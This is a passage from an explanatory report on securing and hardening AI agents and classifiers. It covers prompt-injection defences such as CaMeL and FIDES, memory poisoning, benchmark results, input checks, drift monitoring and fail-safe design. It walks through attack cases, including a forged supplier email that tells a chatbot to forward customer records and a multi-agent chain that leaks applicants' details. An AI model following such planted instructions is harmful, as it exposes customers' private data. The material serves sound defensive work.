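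The limit to one session could also cause problems for agents with long-term memory. Chu describes how a document that an agent retrieves today can corrupt its memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. In a 2025 study of an attack called MINJA, attackers who could only send the agent ordinary queries planted false memories with a success rate of 98.2%. A developer who applies the Rule of Two therefore has to treat the agent's memory as untrustworthy input unless strangers cannot influence it.

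### Six ways to restrict an agent

Some useful tasks, such as emailing a customer what a supplier wrote about a late delivery, need all three properties. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns for such cases. Each limits how untrusted text can affect the agent's actions but also rules out some tasks.

| Pattern | What it forbids | Tasks it rules out | What an attacker can still do |
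|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and may not see their results | Requests outside the list, or a summary of what an action returned | Trigger a different action from the list through the user's message |
| Plan-then-execute | Text that the agent reads after planning may not change which tools it uses | Tasks whose next step depends on what an earlier step found | Change what goes into a planned action, such as the body of an email |
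| Map-reduce | A model that reads one document may not call harmful tools or pass on unchecked text | Tasks that need the full wording of several documents together | Get the attacker's own document misjudged |
| Dual LLM | The model that plans may not read untrusted text | Tasks in which the planner must read a text to decide what to do | Alter the text that the planner passes on unread |
| Code-then-execute | Untrusted text may not change the program that the model wrote for the task | Tasks whose steps nobody can write down in advance | Alter the values that the program handles |
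| Context minimisation | The user's message may not remain in view when the model writes its answer | Answers that depend on the customer's exact words | Influence the first step, before the system removes the message |

For the furniture shop's chatbot, the researchers propose the action selector and context minimisation, because the customer is the most likely attacker. In their example of context minimisation, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to trick it into a large discount. The model first turns the message into a database query for current offers. The system then deletes the message, and the model writes its answer from the offers alone, so the demand for a discount no longer has any effect. But the answer also can't respond to anything else the customer said.

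Map-reduce gets its security from restricting what a model can output. In the researchers' example, an agent has to find this month's invoices among many files and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and returns only yes or no. A malicious file may be wrongly classified as an invoice, but instructions inside it can't make the agent send other files. The payment-fraud classifier is already limited in this way. It can only return a score, so a thief who manipulates a payment's details can at worst cause a wrong score for that payment.

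### A supplier's email, with and without CaMeL

The best-known example of code-then-execute is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed in 2025.

Suppose a customer asks the chatbot to email her the new delivery date for a table. The chatbot can look up orders, search customer records, read suppliers' emails and send email. An attacker has sent an email in the supplier's name, containing a delivery date and an instruction to forward the customer records to an outside address.

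In an undefended agent, one model runs the whole loop of reading the request, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next call. The supplier's email therefore ends up in the same text as the customer's request. If the model follows the instructions in the email, it searches the customer records and sends them to the attacker. Both tools accept the calls because the chatbot has permission to use them. The model may then send the customer her delivery date as if nothing had happened.

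CaMeL splits the work between two models and a piece of ordinary software, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. The privileged model sees the customer's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python, which might look like this:

```
order = find_order(current_customer)
email = latest_supplier_email(order.product)
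date = ask_quarantined_model("When will it arrive?", email)
send_email(order.customer_address, date)
```

The second, quarantined model reads the email and extracts the date. It has no tools, and its answer never goes back to the privileged model. The software, called an interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, its inputs and these records, then allows or denies the call.

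The planted instruction reaches only the quarantined model. The program has no line that searches the customer records, and the email cannot add one, so the records don't leak even if the quarantined model follows the instruction. This step's security doesn't depend on how well either model resists injections.

Separating the models doesn't protect the data that a legitimate plan handles. Suppose a member of staff asks the chatbot to answer a supplier's email using the notes on an order. The quarantined model needs both texts, and a planted instruction can make it copy a customer's phone number from the notes into the reply. The plan then sends that reply to the supplier, as intended. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a similar case formally. Private notes leak in the planned reply when the system has two models but no records of origin. If the system keeps CaMeL's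 records, the interpreter marks any answer as private if one of its inputs was private, so a policy can block the email.

Because the mark depends on the inputs and not on the wording of the answer, the policy would also block a harmless reply based on the same notes. To send it, the retailer would have to list the supplier as a permitted reader or ask an employee to approve the email, and the second option brings back the weakness of human approval.

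### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL doesn't check whether the email is true. In the first example, the attacker can still change the delivery date, and the chatbot will send the false date to the customer. If the program accepts only a date, the attacker can't do much more. If it accepts free text, the message might tell the customer that her order has been cancelled and to call a certain number for a refund. This would be more convincing than ordinary fraud because it would come from the retailer's real address. A stricter policy could refuse all content from untrusted sources, but then the chatbot couldn't pass on any news from suppliers.

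An attacker may also be able to choose between actions that are already in the plan. If the program issues a refund whenever the supplier's email reports a cancellation, a false report triggers a refund. CaMeL prevents the email from adding a new branch to the program, but the email's contents can still determine which existing branch runs.

CaMeL's most important gap for a public chatbot is that it trusts the user's request. This makes sense for a personal assistant, whose user has no reason to attack it. But the retailer's customers may be thieves, and a thief can ask for a plan that searches other people's orders. The retailer therefore needs both CaMeL, to protect the chatbot from malicious instructions in the supplier's email, and the per-customer database restriction, to protect it from malicious requests in the chat window.

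### FIDES and the problem of deciding along the way

Writing the whole program in advance is hard when the right next step depends on what the agent finds. Microsoft's FIDES lets the model choose one step at a time. It attaches two labels to each piece of data, one for who may read it and one for whether it comes from a trusted source (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025).

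The labels combine by fixed rules. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, then only Ben and Carla may read a text made from both:

{Anna, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, David} = {Ben, Carla}

When two documents are combined, anyone who could have written either one could have influenced the resulting text, so if either document is untrusted, the whole text is too.

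Policies then use the labels. One policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if both the decision to take it and all its details come from trusted sources. Another lets the agent send text in a message only if every recipient is permitted to read it. A developer can apply the two policies separately or together.

An ordinary agent would soon become useless under such policies, because the first untrusted email it read would make everything afterwards untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables. The planning model receives only a variable's name, which it can pass to a tool without reading the contents. It can also query a quarantined model about the email and get an answer in a restricted form. A yes or no carries only one bit of information, which leaves practically no room for a planted instruction, although an attacker can still turn a yes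 into a no. The retailer's policy could allow the chatbot to act on a yes or no to "Does this email report a delay?" but not on free text from the same email.

Costa and colleagues prove a guarantee about data that flows directly from one place to another, but it doesn't cover what an observer might infer from the agent's choices. If the chatbot contacts a supplier only when a customer has complained, the supplier learns of the complaint just by getting a message.

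### What the protection costs

The AgentDojo benchmark measures agents' security and usefulness in a simulated office workspace, travel service, bank and Slack messaging service. Agents use tools to carry out 97 ordinary tasks, and 36 further tasks represent an attacker's goals. The benchmark plants instructions for an attacker's goal in the data that an agent reads during an ordinary task, then checks which of the two the agent completes.

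Costa and colleagues ran FIDES and an ordinary agent on the benchmark, both with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks each completed without an attack, and the number of successful injections in separate runs with attacks. They corrected the injection counts by hand after finding that AgentDojo had misclassified some cases.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
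|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no policies | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policies stopped the attacks on both FIDES and the ordinary agent, so the benefit of FIDES is that it completes more tasks under those policies. Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks with policies, while the ordinary agent completed 42% with policies and 84% without them. With o1, which is better at reasoning than GPT-4o, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with policies rose from 8 to 16 percentage points.

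Some of the lost tasks were ones that a secure agent should refuse. Many of the banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The loss therefore depends on what a business uses the agent for. By the researchers' count, the data determined the right steps in 5% of the workspace tasks but in about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks.

The zero in the last column should be read with some caution, because the researchers knew in advance where the attacks would come from. They labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A retailer wouldn't have that information. If it labels the order notes as trusted, forgetting that customers can write in them, the policies will let an injection through.

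Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks vary. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, tested CaMeL's published code on AgentDojo with 629 combinations of task and attack. None of the attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%). The competing defence completed 59, with a low rate of successful attacks. The SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's code to the benchmark, which may have put it at a disadvantage. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the reduction in earlier AgentDojo evaluations as comparatively modest. Ilia Shumailov worked on both that paper and CaMeL. The size of the reduction probably depends heavily on how well the privileged model writes programs.

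AgentDojo's attacks are also fixed, which makes weak defences look strong. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the injections repeatedly, telling it only whether each attempt had worked. PIGuard, a detector that had blocked every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, let through 28% of the rewritten ones. Of five defences that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero, only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls, held up against the rewritten attacks. The result supports restricting actions over detecting malicious text, though the attackers had a small budget and no inside knowledge of the defences.

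Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the choice of action open. A request to "deal with the supplier's email" leaves the agent to take instructions from the email, whereas "tell me the delivery date in the supplier's email" specifies the task. A plan based on the request alone can protect users only if they have said what should happen. The retailer could help by offering customers specific options, such as tracking an order or returning a product, instead of an empty text box.

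### Extensions in 2026

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL's separation of planning and reading to agents that operate a computer. It replaces CaMeL's data policies with restrictions on how the agent may call the quarantined model and with redundant checks, so it protects data differently.

CaMeL checks each tool call just before it happens, so a long task may fail at its last step. The CaMeLoT system of Nikolaou and colleagues checks the whole program before any tool runs. It translates the program into a map of all the paths it could take, and a program called a model checker searches the map for paths that break a rule. The retailer could require a member of staff to approve every refund before the chatbot issues it. If the checker finds a path that breaks this rule, it returns the path as a counterexample, and the privileged model can repair the plan. The map simplifies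 loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans.

Agents that call other agents cause a more serious problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without additional data policies. A coordinating agent asked a second agent for information on job applicants from a database, summarised it, and asked a third to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents correctly treated it as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the third agent, and CaMeL treats requests as trusted. The third agent's privileged model therefore read the planted instruction as part of the request, and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

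The same could happen to the retailer if its chatbot passed the supplier's words to a separate email agent. To prevent this, Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, which gives each agent one channel for trusted instructions and another for untrusted data, and passes on the record of where each value came from. In their tests on an extended version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The gap between the last two figures understates multi-CaMeL's advantage, because the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited the handover between agents, which an attacker who knew the system could target. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, but the loss was modest with the most capable of the five models tested.

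## Handling inputs the system was not designed for

Many problematic inputs come from people who are not attacking the system, and each kind of problem needs its own safeguard. A shop's till may send a fraud classifier a payment with no amount. A bank may launch a new payment method after the classifier was trained. Or customers may switch from cards to phones over a year, until ordinary payments no longer resemble the training data.

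| Problem | Fraud classifier | Support chatbot | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed input | A payment with a negative amount | An order number with a digit missing | Format and range checks |
| Valid but unfamiliar input | A payment through a new service | A question in a language nobody tested | Detection of out-of-distribution input |
| Gradual change in the data | A slow move from cards to phones | More and more questions about new products | Drift monitoring |

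The European standard is strictest about the first safeguard. Under provision 5.2.1-4.1, ETSI requires organisations to "apply checks and sanitisation to data and inputs" when they design a model and when they revise it in response to user feedback. Provisions 5.4.2-2 and 5.4.2-4 only recommend watching for data drift and gradual changes in behaviour. The standard includes a general duty to withstand unexpected inputs, but no provision specifically about recognising unfamiliar ones.

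### Format and range checks

A format check tests whether each field holds the right type of data, and a range check tests whether the value is possible. For a payment, the software can require a positive amount, a currency from a fixed list and an hour between 0 and 23. It can also compare fields and reject, for example, a refund larger than the original payment. These rules are ordinary code that runs before the input reaches the model, so developers can test them thoroughly.

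Repairing a bad input automatically is riskier than rejecting it. For example, if the field for a card's purchases in the last hour arrives empty, the software might fill in a zero. Because zero is a valid value, a stolen card in heavy use would then look unused.

Checks also miss values that are wrong but possible. If a till starts sending amounts in pence instead of pounds, a sale of £12.50 arrives as £1,250, and the check accepts it because some honest customers spend that much.

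A chatbot's software can check little about a customer's message beyond its length. The model's tool calls are easier to check because they have a fixed format. The software can verify that the tool exists and that the order number has the right number of digits. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces failures of this kind to public bug reports. In one, a user's typo ended up in the name of a tool that didn't exist, and the program crashed.

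### A bad file from inside the company

Organisations tend to check input from outsiders but trust what their own software produces. Cloudflare, whose network delivers and protects many websites, had its worst outage since 2019 on 18 November 2025 because of a file it had generated itself.

The file listed the features, or traits of a request, that a machine-learning model used to score each website request by how likely it was to come from a bot. According to Cloudflare's (2025) post-mortem, a database query rebuilt the file every five minutes, and the network copied it to every machine so that the model could keep up with new bots.

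At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions so that users could see details of more tables. The query listed a table's columns without specifying a database, so it now found the same columns in two places and returned duplicates. This doubled the size of the file. The software that read the file had reserved memory for at most 200 features. The model normally used about 60, and the post-mortem doesn't explain how doubling took the file past 200.

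Cloudflare was running two versions of its proxy, the software that handles web traffic, and an oversized file made them fail in different ways. The new version couldn't handle the file, so it crashed and visitors got error pages. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Website owners who used the scores to block bots therefore turned away many real visitors, while those who didn't use them noticed nothing.

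The cause was hard to find because the engineers were changing the database cluster gradually. Some runs of the query produced a good file and others a bad one, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed. The team at first suspected an attack. At 14:24 the team stopped the automatic updates and then restored an earlier file, and most traffic was normal by 14:30.

The limit of 200 was a range check, and it detected the bad file, but the system lacked a sensible response, such as continuing with the previous file. The remedies Cloudflare listed included checking its own configuration files as strictly as files from users.

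The fraud detection company could do the same with its internal files, such as a daily table of exchange rates. Before adopting a new table, the software could look for duplicates, compare the number of rows with yesterday's, and use the table to score a few hundred saved payments. If every payment gets the same score, something is wrong, even if the software hasn't crashed.

### Why confidence is a poor alarm

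A payment can pass every check and still be unlike anything in the training data. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution. There is no mathematical reason to expect the model's confidence to fall whenever it receives one.

A simple fraud classifier adds up evidence into a number *z* and converts it into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Suppose that *z* is the amount in thousands of pounds minus 3, and that no payment in the training data exceeded £5,000. At £5,000, *z* is 2 and the classifier gives an 88% probability of fraud. At £50,000, *z* is 47 and the probability is practically 100%, even though the training data contained no payments near that size. This happens because *p* depends only on how far the input lies from the boundary between fraud and honest payments.

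In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a neural network trained to read handwritten digits, which gave an answer with 91% confidence. But they also found that confidence tends to be lower on mistakes and unfamiliar inputs than on correct answers. Confidence is therefore of some use in detecting both, and later researchers used it as the baseline that a better detector has to beat.

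Higher accuracy on familiar inputs does not guarantee much on altered ones. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 kinds of everyday damage, such as blur, snow and poor compression, to photographs. Image classifiers had become far more accurate over the preceding years, but they still lost about as much accuracy on damaged pictures, relative to clean ones, as earlier classifiers had.

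Language models can now express doubt in words, but they often don't. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered the information given to agents, for example by removing a figure or inserting a wrong one. They then examined 30 runs, across 13 tasks, in which an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed with altered information after completing the same tasks with the original. In 27 of these runs, the agent's written reasoning never mentioned that anything might be wrong. In 13, the agent accepted a false value and used it in its later work. The agent did not express suspicion in any of the 30 runs that the instructions or data had been altered. The researchers audited only this model, which they picked because its performance had dropped the most on one of their benchmarks.

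### Measuring distance from the training data

A separate detector can measure how unusual an input is instead of relying on the model's confidence. One long-established measure, the Mahalanobis distance, takes account of values that normally rise and fall together. For two values *x*₁ and *x*₂, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and a correlation *ρ* between them, the distance *D* is given by:

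*D*² = (*x*₁² − 2*ρx*₁*x*₂ + *x*₂²) / (1 − *ρ*²)

Let *x*₁ be the size of a payment and *x*₂ the cardholder's usual spending, with a correlation of 0.9. A large payment by a big spender, with both values at 2, has a distance of about 2.1. The same payment by someone who usually spends very little, with *x*₂ at −2, has a distance of about 8.9. Range checks would pass both payments, because each value is ordinary by itself.

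Such a detector cannot detect anything that the recorded details don't show. A payment through a new app may fill in the same fields as a card payment and look familiar, even if fraud works differently there. Likewise, a question about a product launched yesterday may be worded like thousands of older questions, so its text gives little sign that the chatbot has no information about the product.

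False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose one payment in a thousand is of a new kind, and the detector flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 payments, it flags 90 new ones and 999 familiar ones, so only about 8% of the alarms are for new kinds of payment. Many unusual payments are honest, such as those made on a first holiday abroad, and the classifier may well score them correctly.

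### Noticing gradual change

Drift is a change in the data over time. No single payment need look odd, so developers have to compare whole periods. One common measure, the population stability index, divides inputs into groups and compares each group's share in the training data, *e*, with its share in recent traffic, *a*:

PSI = the sum over all groups of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*)

If phone payments rise from 20% to 40% of the total and all other payments fall from 80% to 60%, the index is 0.2 × 0.693 + (−0.2) × (−0.288), or about 0.20. By a rule of thumb from credit scoring, values below 0.1 indicate little change and values above 0.25 indicate a large change. A result of 0.20 would justify checking whether the classifier is still accurate on phone payments.

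The index can stay low while the classifier gets worse. If thieves switch from buying televisions to buying groceries, the mix of payments hardly changes, because fraud is a small part of it, but a grocery purchase is now more likely to be fraudulent. The company can detect this only from the true outcomes, which may arrive weeks later, when cardholders dispute charges. It may never learn the outcomes of payments that the classifier blocked, though it can partly fill this gap by having staff investigate a random sample of them.

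The retailer doesn't have the chatbot model's training data, so it can't make the same comparison. It can ask the chatbot a fixed set of questions with known answers every week. A drop in correct answers would reveal a change in the model or the retailer's own systems. The retailer would also have to add recent questions to the set to keep up with changes in what customers want.

### When to leave the decision to a person

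If a classifier can estimate how likely it is to be wrong, it doesn't have to decide every case. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for abstaining in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Let *p* be the probability that the automatic decision is wrong. Acting on that decision costs *p* times the cost of an error on average, while abstaining costs one review. The system should therefore act only if:

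*p* < cost of a review / cost of an error

Suppose a review costs the fraud detection company £5 and an error costs £100. The threshold for review is therefore a 5% chance of error (5/100). At a 3% chance, acting without a review costs £3 on average, which is less than the cost of a review. At 8% it costs £8, so a person should decide.

For a classifier that reports the probability of fraud, this means approving payments below 5%, blocking those above 95% and sending the rest for review. The two kinds of error needn't cost the same. If wrongly blocking an honest customer costs only £20, the company should block a payment when it has less than a 5/20, or 25%, chance of being honest, which is a fraud probability above 75%.

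The calculation assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If they are wrong 2% of the time, each review costs on average £5 plus 2% of £100, or £7, and the threshold rises to 7%. If staff can check only 200 payments a day and the rule sends them 1,000, the company has to raise the threshold further or hire more staff. Deciding what happens to a payment while it waits is part of designing the system to fail safely.

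Chow's rule depends on accurate probabilities. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 3% of the decisions to which it gives a 3% chance of error turn out wrong. Suppose the classifier reports 3% for a group of 10,000 payments but is actually wrong on 10% of them. The rule lets all the automatic decisions stand because their expected cost is £30,000, but the real cost is £100,000. Reviewing every payment would have cost £50,000. If the classifier instead reports 8% when the true figure is 2%, the company spends £50,000 on reviews to prevent errors that would have cost £20,000.

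Developers can correct the classifier's probabilities by comparing them with outcomes on recent payments kept out of training. The correction is reliable only while new payments resemble that sample. Drift and unfamiliar inputs can therefore make the rule fail when it is most needed, which is a good reason to send very unusual payments for review whatever probability the classifier assigns.

Calibration isn't sufficient either. A classifier that got 400 of 10,000 payments wrong and reported a 4% chance of error for every one would be perfectly calibrated, but the rule would never trigger a review and the errors would cost £40,000. If a better model narrowed all 400 errors down to 1,000 doubtful payments, reviewing those would cost £5,000 and prevent every error. Researchers use the term "discrimination" for the ability to separate likely errors from likely successes.

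Language-model agents are still poor at recognizing which tasks they are likely to fail. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, then checked whether success rates would rise if the agent skipped the tasks it rated lowest. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, for most models this was no better than skipping tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit. Most models did somewhat better on GAIA, a benchmark of general questions that require web searches and other tools. The τ-bench result is based on only 26 tasks, because the researchers excluded those with known errors.

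The retailer therefore shouldn't use the chatbot's stated confidence to decide when staff take over. It's safer to use conditions that ordinary code can test, such as an order number that matches no order, a tool that returns an error or a customer who has asked the same question three times.

### How agents cope with ordinary variation

Besides the user's message, an agent reads tool descriptions, policies and the results of earlier steps, any of which can be incomplete, out of date or in an unexpected format. In 2026, several groups measured the effect of these problems by running the same tasks with and without them.

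Rabanser and colleagues reworded each task in five ways, with the typing errors and abbreviations that real users make. In other runs, they made tools fail or changed data formats, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". Most models handled the failures and new formats almost perfectly. Rewording hurt performance more, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of a question can lead to a completely different search. Most of the leading models lost little performance on τ-bench.

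In other benchmarks, by contrast, faulty tools did more harm than odd wording. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with unclear or contradictory requests and with incomplete or wrong tool results. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) disturbed single tool calls at different stages. The table compares their results with those of Zhou and colleagues and Xu and colleagues.

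| Benchmark | What changed | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 in customer service | User requests | 81% to 72% |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 in customer service | Tool results | 81% to 61% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 21 models | Typing errors and rewording | Less than 5% lower |
| Zhou and colleagues, 21 models | Errors when a tool runs | About 30% lower |
| Zhou and colleagues, 21 models | Misleading tool names and descriptions | About 40% lower |
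| Zheng and colleagues, 7 models | Tool names and descriptions | 97.9% to 91.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 7 models | User requests | 97.9% to 77.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 7 models | Errors when a tool runs | 97.9% to 68.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, 7 models | Content of tool results | 97.9% to 45.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, 10 models | One item of information at a time | 21.8% and 26.4% lower on two benchmarks |

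Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the severity of the tests. Rabanser and colleagues made 20% of tool calls fail, but according to their published pseudocode, the test software then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. An error therefore reached the agent in about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). Zhou and colleagues made the first call fail every time and left the retry to the agent. The models also differed, since most of those Zhou and colleagues tested were small, with at most 32 billion parameters.

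Some of the larger losses overstate the everyday risk. Wang and colleagues tuned their disturbances to harm a strong reference model's performance as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable, so their figures are closer to what would happen in bad conditions than in average ones. In the hardest tests by Zheng and colleagues, which removed information from tool results, the average success rate was 14%. But a person who reviewed 20 of the most severe cases found that the right answer was at least partly recoverable in only 7. In the other 13, an agent should report that it can't answer, but the benchmark would count that as a failure.

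Even the newest models lost performance in the tests by Xu and colleagues. On a set of finance, consulting and law tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 5.7% of its score and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scores almost the same as Flash on a general capability index, lost only 4.4%. Each benchmark had 25 tasks and the researchers ran each version once, so small differences between models mean little.

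An error that is hard to notice can do more damage to an agent's work than an obvious one. When Xu and colleagues gave Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High a false description of a tool, its success rate fell by 21 percentage points. Removing a tool lowered it by about 5 points. A missing tool is easier to notice, because a tool with a false description still runs and returns no error.

The retailer can make such problems easier to notice. Zheng and colleagues recommend that tools report where their data came from, how recent it is and whether the call succeeded, in a form software can check. Clear tool names also help. In a small trial with GPT-5.4 mini, adding a readable name beside each obscure tool name raised the number of completed tasks from 21 of 30 to all 30.

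It is best to catch missing information before the agent starts work. On one of the two benchmarks that Xu and colleagues used, removing a detail from the user's request did far more damage than any other change, even though the agent could have asked for it. If a chatbot requires an order number before it begins a return, it doesn't depend on the model to notice that the number is missing.

Developers can also train models on disturbed examples. Zhou and colleagues did this with a small model and found that it also recovered better from tool errors, which its training had not included. The improvement closed only about 27% of the gap.

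A retailer choosing a model can't rely on a general robustness ranking. Xu and colleagues tested ten models on the two benchmarks and found that the rankings were almost unrelated, so the retailer would have to test the candidates on its own customers' questions, with its own tools.

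## Failing safely and recovering

The chatbot will sometimes go wrong even after the retailer has tested it on its own customers' questions, so the retailer has to decide beforehand what should happen when it does. ETSI requires System Operators to tell end-users about a system's potential failure modes (provision 5.3.1-2.1), so somebody has to list them first.

### What can fail

| What fails | Support chatbot | Fraud classifier | When people notice |
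|---|---|---|---|
| The model service | The provider's service goes down | The server that hosts the model crashes | At once |
| A tool or data source | The order lookup returns an error | The cardholder's past spending doesn't load | Quickly, if the tool reports errors |
| A safeguard | The injection detector stops working | An update switches off the range checks | Perhaps never |
| A human reviewer | Staff approve refunds without reading them | Held payments pile up faster than staff can check them | When customers complain |
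| The model's judgement | The chatbot promises a refund that nobody owes | The classifier scores a new type of fraud as honest | When the results come in |

A crashed detector is hard to notice because it raises no alarms, just like a working detector that has found nothing. The retailer can tell the two apart by sending a known attack through the detector every few minutes and checking that the detector blocks it.

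Errors of judgement are harder still. Every server responds and every tool reports success, so ordinary monitoring shows a healthy system.

### Failing closed, failing open or carrying on with less

When a component breaks, a system can fail closed, blocking whatever depended on that component, or fail open, letting it through. For example, a vault door should fail closed, while a fire exit should fail open. A system can also keep running in a reduced mode, with fewer functions or simpler rules.

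Each of the chatbot's functions should handle failure differently. Refunds should fail closed, because a customer who waits a day for a refund loses little and a thief may be waiting for the check to break. If the injection detector stops, the chatbot can keep recommending products once ordinary code has disconnected its order and refund tools. If the model service goes down, the retailer can show a plain order-tracking page and a returns form, neither of which needs a language model.

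For the fraud classifier, failing closed is usually the more expensive choice. Suppose 10,000 payments arrive while it is down, and one in a thousand is fraudulent. With the earlier costs of £100 for a missed fraud and £20 for a wrongly blocked customer, approving everything costs 10 × £100, or £1,000. Blocking everything costs 9,990 × £20, or £199,800. Approving everything is cheaper as long as fewer than one payment in six is fraudulent.

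That share could rise quickly if thieves learned that the classifier was down or took it down themselves. A reduced mode is therefore safer than failing open. For example, the company could approve small payments from cards with a long history, hold large ones for staff to review, and refuse a card after its third payment in an hour. It also needs a rule for held payments that staff don't review in time, since a shopper at a till can't wait long.

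If nobody makes these choices, the outcome depends on how a programmer happened to handle errors, as when two versions of Cloudflare's proxy reacted differently to the same faulty file.

### When two safeguards miss the same attack

Adding a second safeguard seems an obvious way to prepare for the failure of the first. How much it helps depends on whether the two miss the same cases. If each misses a share *p* of attacks, and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is:

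*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

The first term is the probability that both safeguards miss an attack if they are independent, and the second is the increase due to correlation. Suppose each safeguard misses 10% of attacks. If they are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%. With a correlation of 1, both miss the same 10%, so the second safeguard adds no protection.

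Two detectors built on the same base model are likely to make correlated errors, because both inherit whatever that model fails to recognise. The same applies when a language model checks the work of a copy of itself. Training the safeguards separately may not prevent this, since the altered pictures that Szegedy and colleagues made in 2013 also fooled networks trained on different data.

Attackers make the correlation worse by searching for a message that passes both detectors and then reusing it, so the 1% figure is of little use to the retailer.

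The retailer can measure the overlap by running the same attacks through both safeguards and counting those that both miss. For the same reason, this count will understate how often adaptive attackers will get past both. Combining safeguards that work differently helps more. A detector checks the wording of a message, while a £50 refund cap in ordinary code only compares two numbers, so wording that gets past the detector has no effect on the cap.

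A spare model from another provider keeps the chatbot running when the main one is down, but models differ greatly in how often prompt injections succeed against them. If the spare is easier to fool, an attacker has a reason to bring down the main service. The retailer could give the spare fewer tools so that a successful injection does less damage.

### The Waymo stoppages in San Francisco

When many parts of a system rely on the same fallback, it can fail for all of them at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes, though, a car sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark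 signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests led to a backlog.

Waymo (2026) gave the state's regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, a more detailed account. The cars had no notable trouble with dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal, staff took longer to reply, and some cars stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 cars that had been in the affected area recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

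Waymo says the fallback was overloaded because many cars needed it at once. It is much less clear how many of the stops this explains. Waymo says some had other causes, such as heavy traffic, and it did not give the number of requests or the waiting times.

The published figures don't quite explain the overload either. Seven thousand crossings between noon and midnight is about ten a minute. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide as of February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If staffing was similar in December, they could probably have answered ten quick questions a minute. The peak must have been far above the average, or the questions took a long time, or few of the staff were free to help San Francisco. Lost connections may also have contributed, because Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports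 that the power cut knocked out cellular networks too. Waymo attributed the slow replies only to the volume of requests.

Stalled robotaxis could also make the problem worse. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some were blocking others. Staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

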